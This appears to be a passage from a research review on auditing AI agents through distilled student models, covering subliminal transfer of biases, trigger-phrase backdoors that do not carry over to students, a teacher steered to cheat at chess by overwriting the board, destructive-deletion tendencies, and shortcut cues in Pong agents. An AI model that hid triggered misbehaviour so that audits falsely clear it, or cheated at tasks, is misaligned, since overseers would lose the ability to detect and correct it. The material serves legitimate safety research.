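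The training method also affects whether the student inherits the teacher's bias. Many developers use LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights, weaker with very few or very many, and absent when they trained the whole model. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their result may also depend on LoRA.

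The effect can also disappear when the test conditions change. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher biased towards wolves, always using Qwen's standard system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt and 12.9% without it, close to the reported baseline of 8.9%. An auditor should therefore test a student with the system prompt its developer used in training as well as those it will receive in use.

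### A disposition is not a cue

Most of these experiments measure a disposition, a general tendency to act in a certain way, rather than reliance on a particular cue. Dang and colleagues' main experiment shows that a readiness to delete can pass from teacher to student. It does not show which features of a task make either model delete something, because the researchers did not change one feature at a time. If one teacher deleted any file that looked untidy and another deleted only files with "temp" in their names, their students could still have the same overall deletion rate.

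The studies of animal preferences have a similar gap. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when every teacher prefers owls, researchers can't tell whether the student has learned the preference or only the concept of an owl. In Tang and Yen's experiment, students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also became more cautious when only property was at risk, so they had learned some general caution as well as a response to human danger.

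The most important result for audits in Dang and colleagues' paper is that students did not inherit a bias tied to a trigger phrase. Dang and colleagues trained three teachers to choose destruction only when a task contained such a phrase. The teachers made destructive first choices in 18.4%, 34.8% and 64.4% of tasks with the phrase, compared with 6.0%, 11.6% and 7.4% without it. Their students showed no such bias, with differences of −0.6, +0.2 and −1.0 percentage points. An auditor who tested these students, even with the correct trigger phrase, would have falsely cleared all three teachers. Dang and colleagues caution that these teachers saw destructive plans in only half of their training examples, so the bias may have failed to transfer because it was weak, not because it depended on a trigger.

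Weak training is probably not the whole explanation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers refused 99% to 100% of these requests. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused at most 3% of them. The same kind of training passed on some of what other teachers had learned from a science test, raising the students' average score from 26.3% to 31.1%.

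Mansurov and colleagues' explanation is that knowledge of a subject slightly changes a teacher's writing in many places, while a triggered habit changes nothing when the trigger is absent. Recordings without the trigger are like a Pong log with no state where the two rules conflict.

A student can inherit a triggered habit by learning from the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues used three common words, "name", "difference" and "many", as a trigger for refusal. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary requests refused 19.0% to 85.5% of requests with this trigger, although their training included no examples of the triggered refusal. Students trained to match its probabilities on number sequences refused only 2.0% to 9.0%.

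Dubiński and colleagues provide the clearest case of an inherited cue. They trained teachers to answer in French when a question included a female name and in English otherwise, then trained students on number sequences that contained neither names nor French. After learning from the teachers' probabilities, the students answered in French on 23.5% of questions with female names and on none with male names. The effect extended to female names the teachers had never seen in training.

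This transfer was fragile. The three students answered in French at rates ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. When the researchers applied LoRA of the same size to all of the model's layers instead of only the attention layers, the rate never exceeded 1%. A student trained only on the numbers a teacher wrote, without the teacher's probabilities, first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

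| Triggered behaviour | Student learns from written outputs | Student learns from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| destructive first choice (Dang and colleagues) | none | not tested |
| refusal (Mansurov and colleagues) | 0% to 3% | 2% to 85.5% |
| answering in French (Dubiński and colleagues) | up to 17.0%, after millions of examples | 23.5% on average |

The middle column applies to behavioural cloning. A cloned student's failure to respond to a trigger is therefore very weak evidence that its teacher doesn't respond either. A student that does respond is stronger evidence that its teacher does too, provided that a student copied in the same way from an unbiased teacher does not respond.

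General dispositions transfer more easily from teacher to student, even in tasks that require many steps. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at a computer chess game in nearly every episode, for instance by overwriting the board state. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences cheated in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

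### When the student exaggerates a flaw

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the students always showed less of the trait than their teachers. But a student can show more of a trait than its teacher in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model that learned mathematics from a larger one and ended up writing endless, repetitive answers.

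| | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Answers cut off at the length limit | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Answers with severe repetition | 0.0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

The teacher hardly ever wrote such answers, but it scored them highly. The score for each token, the word or piece of a word that the model writes next, is:

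score = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the score is log(1.5), or about 0.41, and training makes the token more likely. Once an answer has started to repeat itself, the next word is easy to predict. This is probably why a teacher can give high probabilities to a loop that it would rarely start.

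Before training the student, Cui and colleagues sorted its answers into ten groups by the teacher's score. The highest-scoring group contained almost no correct answers, and its answers were often too long or repetitive. Training then made these answers more common. With a different teacher and student, the highest-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct, and training raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1% without causing severe repetition.

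When the researchers ignored answers that reached the length limit during training, the first student recovered, and its average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. This confirms that the collapse depended on the student's own bad answers receiving high scores.

An auditor who saw only the collapsed student might wrongly conclude that its teacher also writes in loops. But the student does reveal a flaw in how the teacher scores text, which barely affects the teacher's own answers but matters if a developer plans to use the teacher to train or judge other models.

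### Dropping cues that teachers do not share

Distillation can also remove a teacher's misaligned cues. Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated pendulum that an agent must swing upright and balance. They hid the three measurements that fully describe the pendulum among 27 others. Ten of the 27 were mixtures of the real measurements, computed by a different formula in each version of the task. An agent could use these mixtures in its own version, but they would mislead it in others.

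One student learned to match the outputs of 12 teachers, each trained on a different level. The teachers responded to the three real measurements and to many of the mixtures, but the student responded only to the real measurements. A single rule based on the real measurements would fit all 12 teachers, while no single rule based on the mixtures would. This filtering began to appear with about four teachers.

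Like Gross and colleagues, Guillet and colleagues measured reliance by how sensitive the network was to small changes in its inputs, not by interventions. Their method also differs from plain cloning because the student chose the actions during training and matched the teachers' estimates of future reward for every action.

They repeated the experiment on CoinRun, with 50 teachers that had each learned a single level. The student performed about as well as the teachers on those levels and also solved more than half of 100 new ones. However, its policy was simply to run right, the same habit that misled Langosco and colleagues' agent, and jump as soon as possible. The student could drop details that mattered to only one teacher, but nothing in its training discouraged a habit that worked in all 50 levels.

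This kind of student may be safer than any of its teachers, but it is poor evidence about them. It may pass an audit even though one of the teachers relies on something found only in that teacher's own level. A failure caused by a shared cue does give the auditor some reason to suspect all the teachers.

### Dropping a cue for an easier one

A student can also drop its teacher's cue when it has only one teacher. Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this with image classifiers in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*. Their pictures contained three separate clues to the correct label: a photograph of an object, a picture of an item of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. By including or removing each clue, they could test directly which ones a model used.

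Teachers and students were trained on every combination of clues. When the box was available to both teacher and student, they relied on it and largely ignored the pictures. In some cases, the student also learned to use the clothing, although its teacher never had. The teacher had labelled the images correctly from the box, and the clothing in the student's training images matched those labels, so the student could learn to predict them from the clothing.

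Another of their experiments shows a dropped cue more clearly. Each example was a string of bits with two rules for finding the label, one hard and one simple. The teacher had learned only the hard rule. If the simple rule gave the right label in all of the student's training examples, the student learned that rule instead of the hard one, even though it was trained on the teacher's probabilities and not just its answers. If the simple rule failed in some examples, the student did learn the hard rule, but it learned more slowly when those examples were rarer.

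As in the Pong example, an audit of this student would give a false alarm if the simple rule were the misaligned one and a false clearance if the hard rule were. But these students are classifiers, so the experiments do not cover closed-loop behaviour.

Wu and colleagues also tried two ways of making the student a closer copy. One trains the student to respond to small changes in the input as its teacher does. When the teacher used only the hard rule, this method helped the student learn that rule faster, as long as some examples separated it from the simple rule. The other method matches the two models' internal features. On the image tests, it brought their outputs closest together but reduced accuracy by around 40%, perhaps partly because the researchers stopped training after a fixed time. Both methods require access to the teacher's internals, which an auditor with only a log of its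 actions does not have.

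## Case studies of readable students of game-playing agents

Most of the students described so far were neural networks, but some researchers copy agents into decision trees or short programs, which a person can read. A tree's moves can depend only on the features in its tests, so a reader can list every feature that might be a cue for the student.

Software can also prove some properties of a tree, because a tree divides all states into a limited number of regions with one rule in each. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) measured how far the readings in a Pong state could shift before the chosen move changed. The calculation for a tree took under three seconds on each of five states. A specialised tool for neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

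*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of readability separately: how easily a person can follow a single decision and how easily they can read the whole policy. The researchers rewrote trees, linear formulas and neural networks as plain Python, then measured how long each took to choose a move and how much code it needed. Trees were faster than neural networks because each move uses only one path through the tree, but a small neural network could need less code than a tree with a similar number of parameters. An audit requires reading the whole policy, since a misaligned rule may be in a branch that the agent seldom uses.

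### VIPER

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, trains a tree in rounds. The first tree learns from the teacher's own games. Each later tree also learns from states that the previous tree reached, labelled with the teacher's moves, as in DAgger. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the data so that states where a wrong move is costly appear more often. The weight of a state s is:

weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) for any action a

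V(s) is the average future reward when the teacher plays on from state s, and Q(s, a) is the average when it first takes action a in s.

Two invented Pong states illustrate how VIPER weights states. In the first, the ball is moving away, and the average future reward is 0.90 after the teacher's move and 0.88 after the worst move. The weight is the difference, 0.02. In the second, the ball is about to pass the paddle, the rewards are 0.90 and −0.50, and the weight is 1.40. VIPER is therefore 70 times as likely to draw the second state.

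The weighting concentrates a small tree's tests on states where the choice of move affects the score. In Atari Pong, VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, counting both tests and final moves. DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967.

The weighting is a drawback for an auditor because states where every move earns the same reward have a weight of zero, so the tree never learns a habit that the teacher shows only in those states. A cue that seldom affects reward can therefore be missing from the student even when the recordings contain many examples of it. However, the weight depends on the worst available move, so a harmless habit can survive if it occurs in states where some other move would be disastrous.

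The weighting could also remove the evidence that distinguishes the ball rule from the paddle rule. If the two rules conflict mostly in states where the ball is far from the player, VIPER will rarely sample those states.

When a teacher provides action probabilities but no estimates of future reward, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of Q. The weight is then high wherever the teacher gives some move a very low probability, so a habit that the teacher follows with near certainty would keep a high weight even if it earned no reward.

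The Pong student, a decision tree, could not have revealed whether its teacher relied on the opponent's paddle, because the student's inputs described only the ball and the player's own paddle. The teacher played from screen images that showed the opponent, and both models scored a perfect 21. If the teacher did rely on the opponent's paddle, an audit of the tree would have wrongly cleared the teacher.

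Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a tree never loses a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes got the maximum score in all its test games, but the proof software found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The neural teacher did not fail in this case, although the researchers could not rule out other failures. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the software then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Neither result carries over to the teacher, so an auditor who relied on the tree would have reported a flaw the teacher did not have, and could have wrongly cleared the teacher after the repair.

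### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues found the paddle cue by reading a decision tree. Their readable agent starts from a list of on-screen objects and their positions. Fixed formulas turn this list into relations such as distances and speeds. A small network with two layers of 64 units learns through reward to choose moves from these relations, and VIPER then copies the network into a tree.

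In the Pong state the researchers examined, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led them to examine the opponent's movement, and they found that the height of its paddle closely tracks the ball's. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable feature.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. They made the same change for a separate agent that had learned from screen images. For comparison, a human player in an earlier study scored 14.6 in ordinary Pong.

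| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | Result with the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Readable agent | 17.2 | level of random play |
| Pixel-based agent | 16.4 | level of random play |
| Readable agent trained without the opponent as an input | 17.5 | still plays successfully |
| Random play | −20.7 | – |

The pixel-based agent failed even to catch the ball when the opponent was hidden. The usual checks had not suggested this would happen. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played sensibly.

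The tree was a copy of the small network inside the readable agent. The pixel-based agent was trained separately on different inputs and was never distilled into a tree, so the only evidence about it comes from the intervention. The researchers used the tree only to choose which object to hide. The case shows that two separately trained agents depended on the opponent, probably because the game rewards this, but it does not show that copying passed the cue from one to the other.

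One weakness of hiding the opponent is that an agent that has always seen one may fail simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. Delfosse and colleagues also tried a version in which the opponent stays visible but freezes after returning the ball, and many agents failed there too. Every object is still on the screen, so a missing object can't explain that failure. The agent trained without the opponent shows that the game remains playable when the opponent is hidden.

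### INTERPRETER and its edited programs

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) aimed for students short enough to read in full. Their method, INTERPRETER, first removes features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles. It then adds the difference between every pair of remaining features, so a single test can compare the heights of the paddle and the ball. It fits ten trees in turn, adding 10,000 states labelled by the teacher each time. It keeps the tree that performs best in the game and rewrites it as a Python program.

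With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat their teachers in six of eight Atari games. They could not match their teachers in Tennis or control two simulated walking and hopping robots. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) describes the same limit for earlier methods, whose trees perform poorly when a tree approximates the teacher badly.

In Pong, trees of the same size scored about as well on average without VIPER's weighting, which contradicts Bastani and colleagues' result. Kohler and colleagues suggest that this may be due to poor estimates of future reward, the paired features, or how they limited tree size. How much the weighting changes a student's cues may therefore depend on details like these.

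One of their Pong programs scored 15.5 using six conditions. One condition tested the opponent's vertical position, but only when the ball was roughly in the opponent's half of the screen. The researchers replaced the opponent's vertical position with the ball's in that condition. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped when the opponent froze. Delfosse and colleagues had needed to retrain their agent to remove the same cue.

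In Seaquest, a submarine game, players are supposed to rescue divers, according to the manual, but the game gives more immediate rewards for shooting enemies. By watching both models play, the researchers saw that neither the teacher nor the student program reliably brought divers to the surface, a fault that came from the reward. They then added one rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine up once it has collected a diver, and the share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

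The Pong condition is weaker evidence about the teacher, because the tree may have inherited the cue from the teacher or added it. To find out, someone would have to freeze the opponent while the teacher plays. Either way, editing the program leaves the teacher unchanged.

INTERPRETER's copy of a human rule for fertilising maize shows how misleading it can be to read a student's program as an account of its teacher. The rule, as Kohler and colleagues describe it, applies set amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program chose the same amount as the rule every time, but its conditions also involve nitrogen, grain weight, biomass and growth stage, none of which the rule needs. These quantities change over the season, so they can stand in for the date. The researchers present the program as an explanation of the human rule, and an agricultural expert confirmed that the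 features it uses make sense. But because the program uses these extra cues, it could depart from the rule if a drought stunted the crop.

### When the student beats its teacher

INTERPRETER programs with as few as 16 nodes scored higher than their teachers on simple control tasks and three Atari games (Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders). In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) found that trees trained by plain behavioural cloning also outperformed their teacher on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part arm in as few steps as possible. The teacher needed 102.0 steps on average, while cloned trees of six sizes needed 82.4 to 93.6.

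A student that outscores its teacher may be the better agent to deploy, but it isn't an exact copy, because an exact copy would have the same average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the teacher averages 0.80 and the student averages 0.90. If we pair each of the student's games with one of the teacher's, the scores in a pair can differ by at most 1, so they must differ in at least 10% of the pairs. The two may behave differently in many more games, since some differences don't affect the score and others cancel out in the average.

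A simpler student can play better for several reasons. A small tree can't reproduce a teacher's erratic moves, so it keeps only the general pattern. In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues found that only sufficiently simple students could solve Pong, and they suggest that simplicity prevents overfitting. If the teacher picks its moves at random from its probabilities, a tree that always makes the most likely move will also avoid some of the teacher's mistakes. INTERPRETER also keeps the best-scoring tree of the ten, which favours any tree whose departures from the teacher happen to raise its score.

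The missing behaviour could be harmless noise or a misaligned cue, and the score does not show which. If the cue lost the teacher points, a student that drops it will play better and pass an audit that the teacher would fail. But a student can also play better than its teacher and keep the cue. Following the opponent's paddle loses very few points in ordinary Pong, so a tree could improve on the teacher's other moves and still fail when the opponent disappears.

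A student can also match its teacher's score without being a good copy. In Li and colleagues' Pong experiment, VIPER's tree matched the teacher's perfect score, but the states it reached were less like the teacher's than those reached by a second tree with a similar score. A third tree, which learned only from the teacher's own games, stayed about as close to the teacher's states as the second tree but scored −7.6.

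### Shortcuts in other Atari games

The Pong result led to a wider search for shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested trained agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, one change stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, another removed the monkeys and falling coconuts.

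They chose easier versions because an agent that fails a harder game may lack the skill. To check that the changes made the games easier, they had about 130 people practise one of 15 games, then play both the original and an altered version. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. Every type of agent tested did worse overall on the altered games. Even IMPALA, which stayed above expert human level on average, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

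Blüml and colleagues conclude that these agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results show that the agents depend on something the changes affected, but most of the results don't show what. An agent might fail among stopped cars because it normally times its crossing by the cars' movement, or because it has never encountered this state and its network responds unpredictably. The Pong result is more specific because the researchers had identified the opponent's paddle as a possible cue before they changed it.

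The tree-based agents had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. Agents that receive a list of objects were also barely affected by changes of colour. This robustness is a problem when an auditor uses such an agent as a stand-in for a pixel-based teacher, because a student that never receives colours will pass any colour test, even if its teacher would fail.

### How often a reading misleads

A case study can show that a cue exists if someone changes the feature and the agent's behaviour changes with it, but not how often readings like this one mislead. Researchers may be more likely to publish a reading that an intervention confirmed, and they can only read students of games that small programs can play. Kohler and colleagues' 2025 comparison included roughly 40,000 students, but only about 400 played Atari games, and none of them solved Seaquest. Kohler and colleagues compared scores, speed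 and size, but did not test whether each student used its teacher's cues.

Two trees copied from the same teacher can also suggest different explanations of its behaviour. Li and colleagues distilled an agent for a commercial fighting game into one tree by plain cloning and another by training that favoured moves with higher expected reward. The first tree based its attacks mostly on basic information such as the distance to the opponent, while the second relied more on which combination of attacks was in progress. The researchers call the second explanation more reasonable, but they did not test it by changing these features and observing the teacher. An auditor who prefers the more reasonable explanation may miss a misaligned cue, because such cues often look unreasonable to someone who knows what the agent is supposed to do.

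Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods, and INTERPRETER received the highest ratings for being explainable, interpretable and trustworthy. The practitioners did not judge whether the policies matched their teachers, so the ratings don't show whether a student copies its teacher's misaligned cues.

Measuring an error rate requires teachers whose real rules are known. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used hand-written agents that search a simulated building for victims. They distilled each agent into a decision tree and had a language model explain individual decisions from the paths they followed through the tree. A human expert checked 20 GPT-4 explanations for agents that prioritised exploration and were pursuing a long-term goal. Eighteen gave the right overall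 strategy, but only 5 gave the right specific goal. Some of these errors may have come from the language model rather than the tree, and the agents were much simpler than a trained network.

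## Experiments that query the teacher

An auditor queries a teacher by giving it a state and recording the action it chooses. The state can be one that no recording contains, so a query can reveal which cue the teacher follows when the recordings leave this undecided. Some states reveal more than others, and query methods differ mainly in how they choose states.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, queries the teacher in the states that the student reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

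1. Record the teacher doing the task and train a first student on the recordings.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then keep the student that does best on validation data.

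If a cloned driver drifts towards the edge of the road, the next round of training includes states near the edge, each with the teacher's steering correction. Ross and colleagues also let the teacher take some of the steps while the student collects states, because early students make mistakes that later ones will not repeat. Letting the teacher act only in the first round often worked best in practice. The linear error bound covers students trained this way if the teacher can recover from their mistakes.

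Czarnecki and colleagues measured how much the choice of states matters. They generated 1,000 grid worlds, each a 20-by-20 map with walls and rewards in random places, and trained students to match a teacher's action probabilities. They varied which policy chose the moves during training.

| Who chose the moves during training | Training steps needed to recover the teacher's performance | Where this student matched the teacher best |
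|---|---|---|
| the student | fewest | states that students reach |
| the teacher | about 3 times as many | states that the teacher reaches |
| a uniformly random policy | about 10 times as many | the state space as a whole |

Students that chose their own moves also matched the teacher better across the whole state space than students that watched the teacher move. The advantage shrank when the teacher acted more randomly, presumably because it then visited more of the map.

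An audit that changes the environment often leads to states that neither the teacher nor the student normally reaches. In those states, students trained on data collected with random moves copied the teacher most closely. But Czarnecki and colleagues note that random collection does not scale to larger problems. Their students were also tables with a separate entry for every state, so they had no features to confuse, and the result is only about which states the training data covered.

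*Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2024) compared the two practical options with neural networks, letting either the student or the teacher choose the moves during training. On 11 Atari games, students about a quarter of the teacher's size reached 94% of its score when they chose the moves and 86% when the teacher did. On new levels of four games, including CoinRun, the figures were 78% and 72%. On four simulated robots, both methods reached 99%. These scores do not show which cues the students used.

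### Why DAgger can leave the cue undecided

DAgger repairs drift because drifting takes the student to new states, where the teacher corrects it. DAgger fixes reliance on a wrong cue only if that reliance also takes the student to new states. The student that waits for the brake light is an easy case because, when it fails to brake, it reaches states with a pedestrian close ahead and the light off. The teacher's answer in those states is to brake, and the student learns to do the same.

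In Pong, a student with the wrong rule gets no such correction, because both rules return the ball. If the rules still conflict in 2% of the states that the student reaches, a developer needs an average of 1/0.02 = 50 independent queries to get one informative answer, and 149 for a 95% chance of at least one. When conflicts come in blocks of ten frames, a developer who queries every frame needs nearly 500 queries on average. Querying one frame from each block reduces the average to 50.

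In CoinRun's training levels, the share of informative states can be zero, so DAgger could run forever without distinguishing a coin-seeker from an agent that runs right. The experimenter has to move the coin to tell them apart.

An auditor who can build a state for the teacher can create a conflict between the rules instead of waiting for one to occur. In Pong, the auditor puts the ball above the player's paddle and the opponent's paddle below the player's. A teacher using the ball rule moves up and a teacher using the paddle rule moves down, so one move identifies the rule if the teacher always follows one of the two. If the teacher follows its rule only 95% of the time, and the auditor initially considers the two rules equally likely, one move gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the rule it matches, and two moves that match the same rule give 361 to 1.

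### Targeted queries

Building that state is easy when the auditor already suspects that the opponent's paddle is the cue. De Haan and colleagues devised a way to find useful states when the teacher might use any subset of the features.

The method first trains a single network to stand in for a family of students, one for each subset of features. For each training example, it draws a random subset, sets all the other features to zero, and gives the network the remaining features and a list of which features were kept. The network learns to predict the teacher's action from these inputs. After training, choosing a subset makes the network act as a student that uses only those features.

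They then run a mixture of these students in the environment, collect the states they reach, and score each state by how much the students disagree there:

disagreement(x) = average over subsets G of KL(π_G(x), π_mix(x))

Here π_G(x) is the set of action probabilities from the student that uses subset G, and π_mix(x) is the average over all subsets. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are equal. Suppose there are only two candidates in Pong, a ball-only student and a paddle-only student. If both give "up" a probability of 0.95 in a state, the disagreement is 0. If one gives it 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is 0.5 and the disagreement is about 0.49.

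The researchers query the teacher only in the states with the highest scores and keep the subset of features whose predictions best fit the teacher's answers. Three features give eight subsets to compare, but Hopper's 14 features give 16,384. To avoid trying them all, the researchers give each feature a weight, assume that a subset's fit depends on the sum of its features' weights, and estimate the weights from a sample of subsets.

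In experiments on MountainCar and Hopper with the teacher's previous action as the planted cue, a small number of queries was enough to identify the features the teacher actually used. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. However, the students chosen by targeted queries got somewhat lower rewards than students that never received the previous action.

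Querying the teacher did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the teacher is an imperfect proxy for reward. The failure is a warning for audits too, even though auditors care more about agreement than reward, because a student restricted to the features the teacher actually uses should also have played well.

A second version of the method did work on Atari. It runs the candidate students and favours the subsets of features that earn the most reward, so it needs no teacher. In Pong and UpNDown, its students matched those that had never seen the planted number. But this version selects the features that make a good player, which may not be the ones the teacher uses. If a Pong teacher follows the opponent's paddle but following the ball earns slightly more, choosing by reward would select the ball and falsely clear the teacher.

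Both versions assume that each input number describes one thing. To test this assumption, the researchers rotated MountainCar's three input numbers so that each combined the car's position, its speed and the previous action. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| How the method chose the subset | Separate features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| 20 queries to the teacher | −140 | −165 |
| 30 trial episodes scored by reward | −137 | −145 |

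After the rotation, each number contains part of the real cues and part of the planted one, so no subset of the numbers keeps all the real cues and excludes the planted one. Image pixels pose a similar problem. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, and it had to keep the ball, the paddles and the planted number apart.

With targeted queries, the students don't have to be faithful copies of the teacher, because they only help choose the queries and the evidence comes from the teacher's own responses. But the cue has to be among the candidate features, and the students have to reach states where it matters, which may never happen in CoinRun's training levels.

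### Setting the starting state

Experimenters sometimes can't query the teacher in the middle of an episode. For example, they can't safely put a human driver in front of a pedestrian. But they can often choose how an episode begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) used this control to find features that a student should ignore.

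They set the starting state at random, from a distribution that covers every possibility, and record the teacher from there. For each feature of the observation, they then look for a part of the starting state that passes two statistical tests:

- the feature depends on that part of the state at the first step
- one of the teacher's actions over the next few steps also depends on it

If no part of the state passes both tests, the experimenters hide the feature from the student. The tests have to use the start of the episode because almost everything later depends on what happened before. Random starts remove the remaining common causes.

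The researchers tried this on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and added a coloured square to the screen that showed the teacher's previous action. At the first step the square's colour was unrelated to the cart or the pole, so the method hid it. The student then did much better than an ordinary clone and almost as well as one trained with the square painted over by hand. In Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, a moving dot showed the previous action. The method again clearly beat ordinary cloning but fell short of painting over the dot, probably because the network that compressed the images had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the image.

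Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited recordings and under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that the teacher uses. One assumption is that spurious information does not fool the teacher, meaning that it responds only to features that derive from the underlying state. A teacher with a misaligned cue may violate this assumption. If the CartPole teacher had relied on the coloured square, the method would still have hidden the square, and the student would have passed an audit that its teacher would fail.

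The assumption does hold for the opponent's paddle in Pong, which is part of the game's state. Suppose the experimenter sets the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle independently, each equally likely to be above or below the player's paddle. The two rules then conflict in half of all starts instead of 2% of states, so on average one episode in two is informative. Only a teacher using the paddle rule would move differently depending on where the opponent starts. The test should use only the first few moves, because the opponent's position later affects where it returns the ball, and therefore how any teacher moves.

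### Querying around recorded states

When the teacher is a program that accepts any state, a developer can also query it on altered versions of recorded states. Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022), in *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*, added a little random noise to each recorded state, queried the teacher for its action in the altered state, and trained the student on that action. They compared this with a common shortcut that adds the same noise but reuses the teacher's original action.

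In three simulated tasks (humanoid running, humanoid running through corridors, and peg insertion), the students trained on fresh answers needed far fewer recorded episodes to perform well. The shortcut did about as well as ordinary cloning. Fresh answers also helped when the student was much smaller than its teacher. In a version of the peg task where the teacher knew the target's position and the student had only a camera image, ordinary cloning and the shortcut both failed, but training on fresh answers worked once there were enough recordings.

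The shortcut is risky for an audit because it trains the student to keep the same action when a feature changes. If the developer moves the opponent's paddle a little and reuses the old action, the student learns to rely less on the paddle's position, even if the teacher would have changed its action. Querying the teacher again preserves that change.

Small changes may still fail to separate two cues. Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are both 10 pixels above the player's paddle, and the developer moves each independently by random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 pixels puts one below the player's paddle and leaves the other above it less than once in a million tries. With a standard deviation of 10 pixels, this happens in about 27% of tries, but the larger noise also produces positions that the game would rarely or never produce.

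Galashov and colleagues' method needs several extra queries for each recorded state, which they say could become a problem if each query takes a lot of resources. Covering the whole state space evenly would take far more queries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

### On-policy distillation of language-model agents

In 2026, many developers train language-model agents by on-policy distillation, which is closely related to DAgger. The student attempts a task over several turns, and in each turn it writes its reasoning and a command, then reads the result. The teacher reads the same history and gives a probability for each token that could come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the approach back to DAgger. Both methods use states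 that the student reached, but in on-policy distillation the teacher usually supplies probabilities, while DAgger needs only an action.

Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token. Others save compute by scoring only the token that the student wrote, using the same log-ratio as in the experiment where a student ended up writing in loops. Song and Zheng point out that a low score makes the student's token less likely without identifying the token that the teacher prefers. Suppose that in some situation the teacher starts a deletion command with probability 0.9 and the student does so with probability 0.0001. The student starts the command about once in every 10,000 visits to that situation, so the teacher hardly ever scores it. The student may therefore never learn a habit of the teacher's that it never tries, and an audit of the student would miss that habit.

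*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment passes from teacher to student even in on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores tokens that the student sampled.

Other evidence suggests that the method mostly makes the student more likely to do things it could already do. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. The trained student solved more problems than the original model with a few attempts per problem, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts rose towards 1,024. This is only a hint that students may fail to pick up entirely new behaviour, because a mathematical skill differs from a misaligned cue.

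Wang, Wang and colleagues also found that the strongest of their four teachers produced the worst student, whose accuracy on a hard competition test stayed near 2% throughout training. A smaller teacher produced the best student. To explain this, they subtracted the teacher's average score for the student's wrong answers from its average score for the right ones. The difference was negative for the strongest teacher, so its scores pushed the student towards wrong answers, although the teacher could solve the problems itself. An auditor who judged this teacher's ability by its student's accuracy would badly underestimate it.

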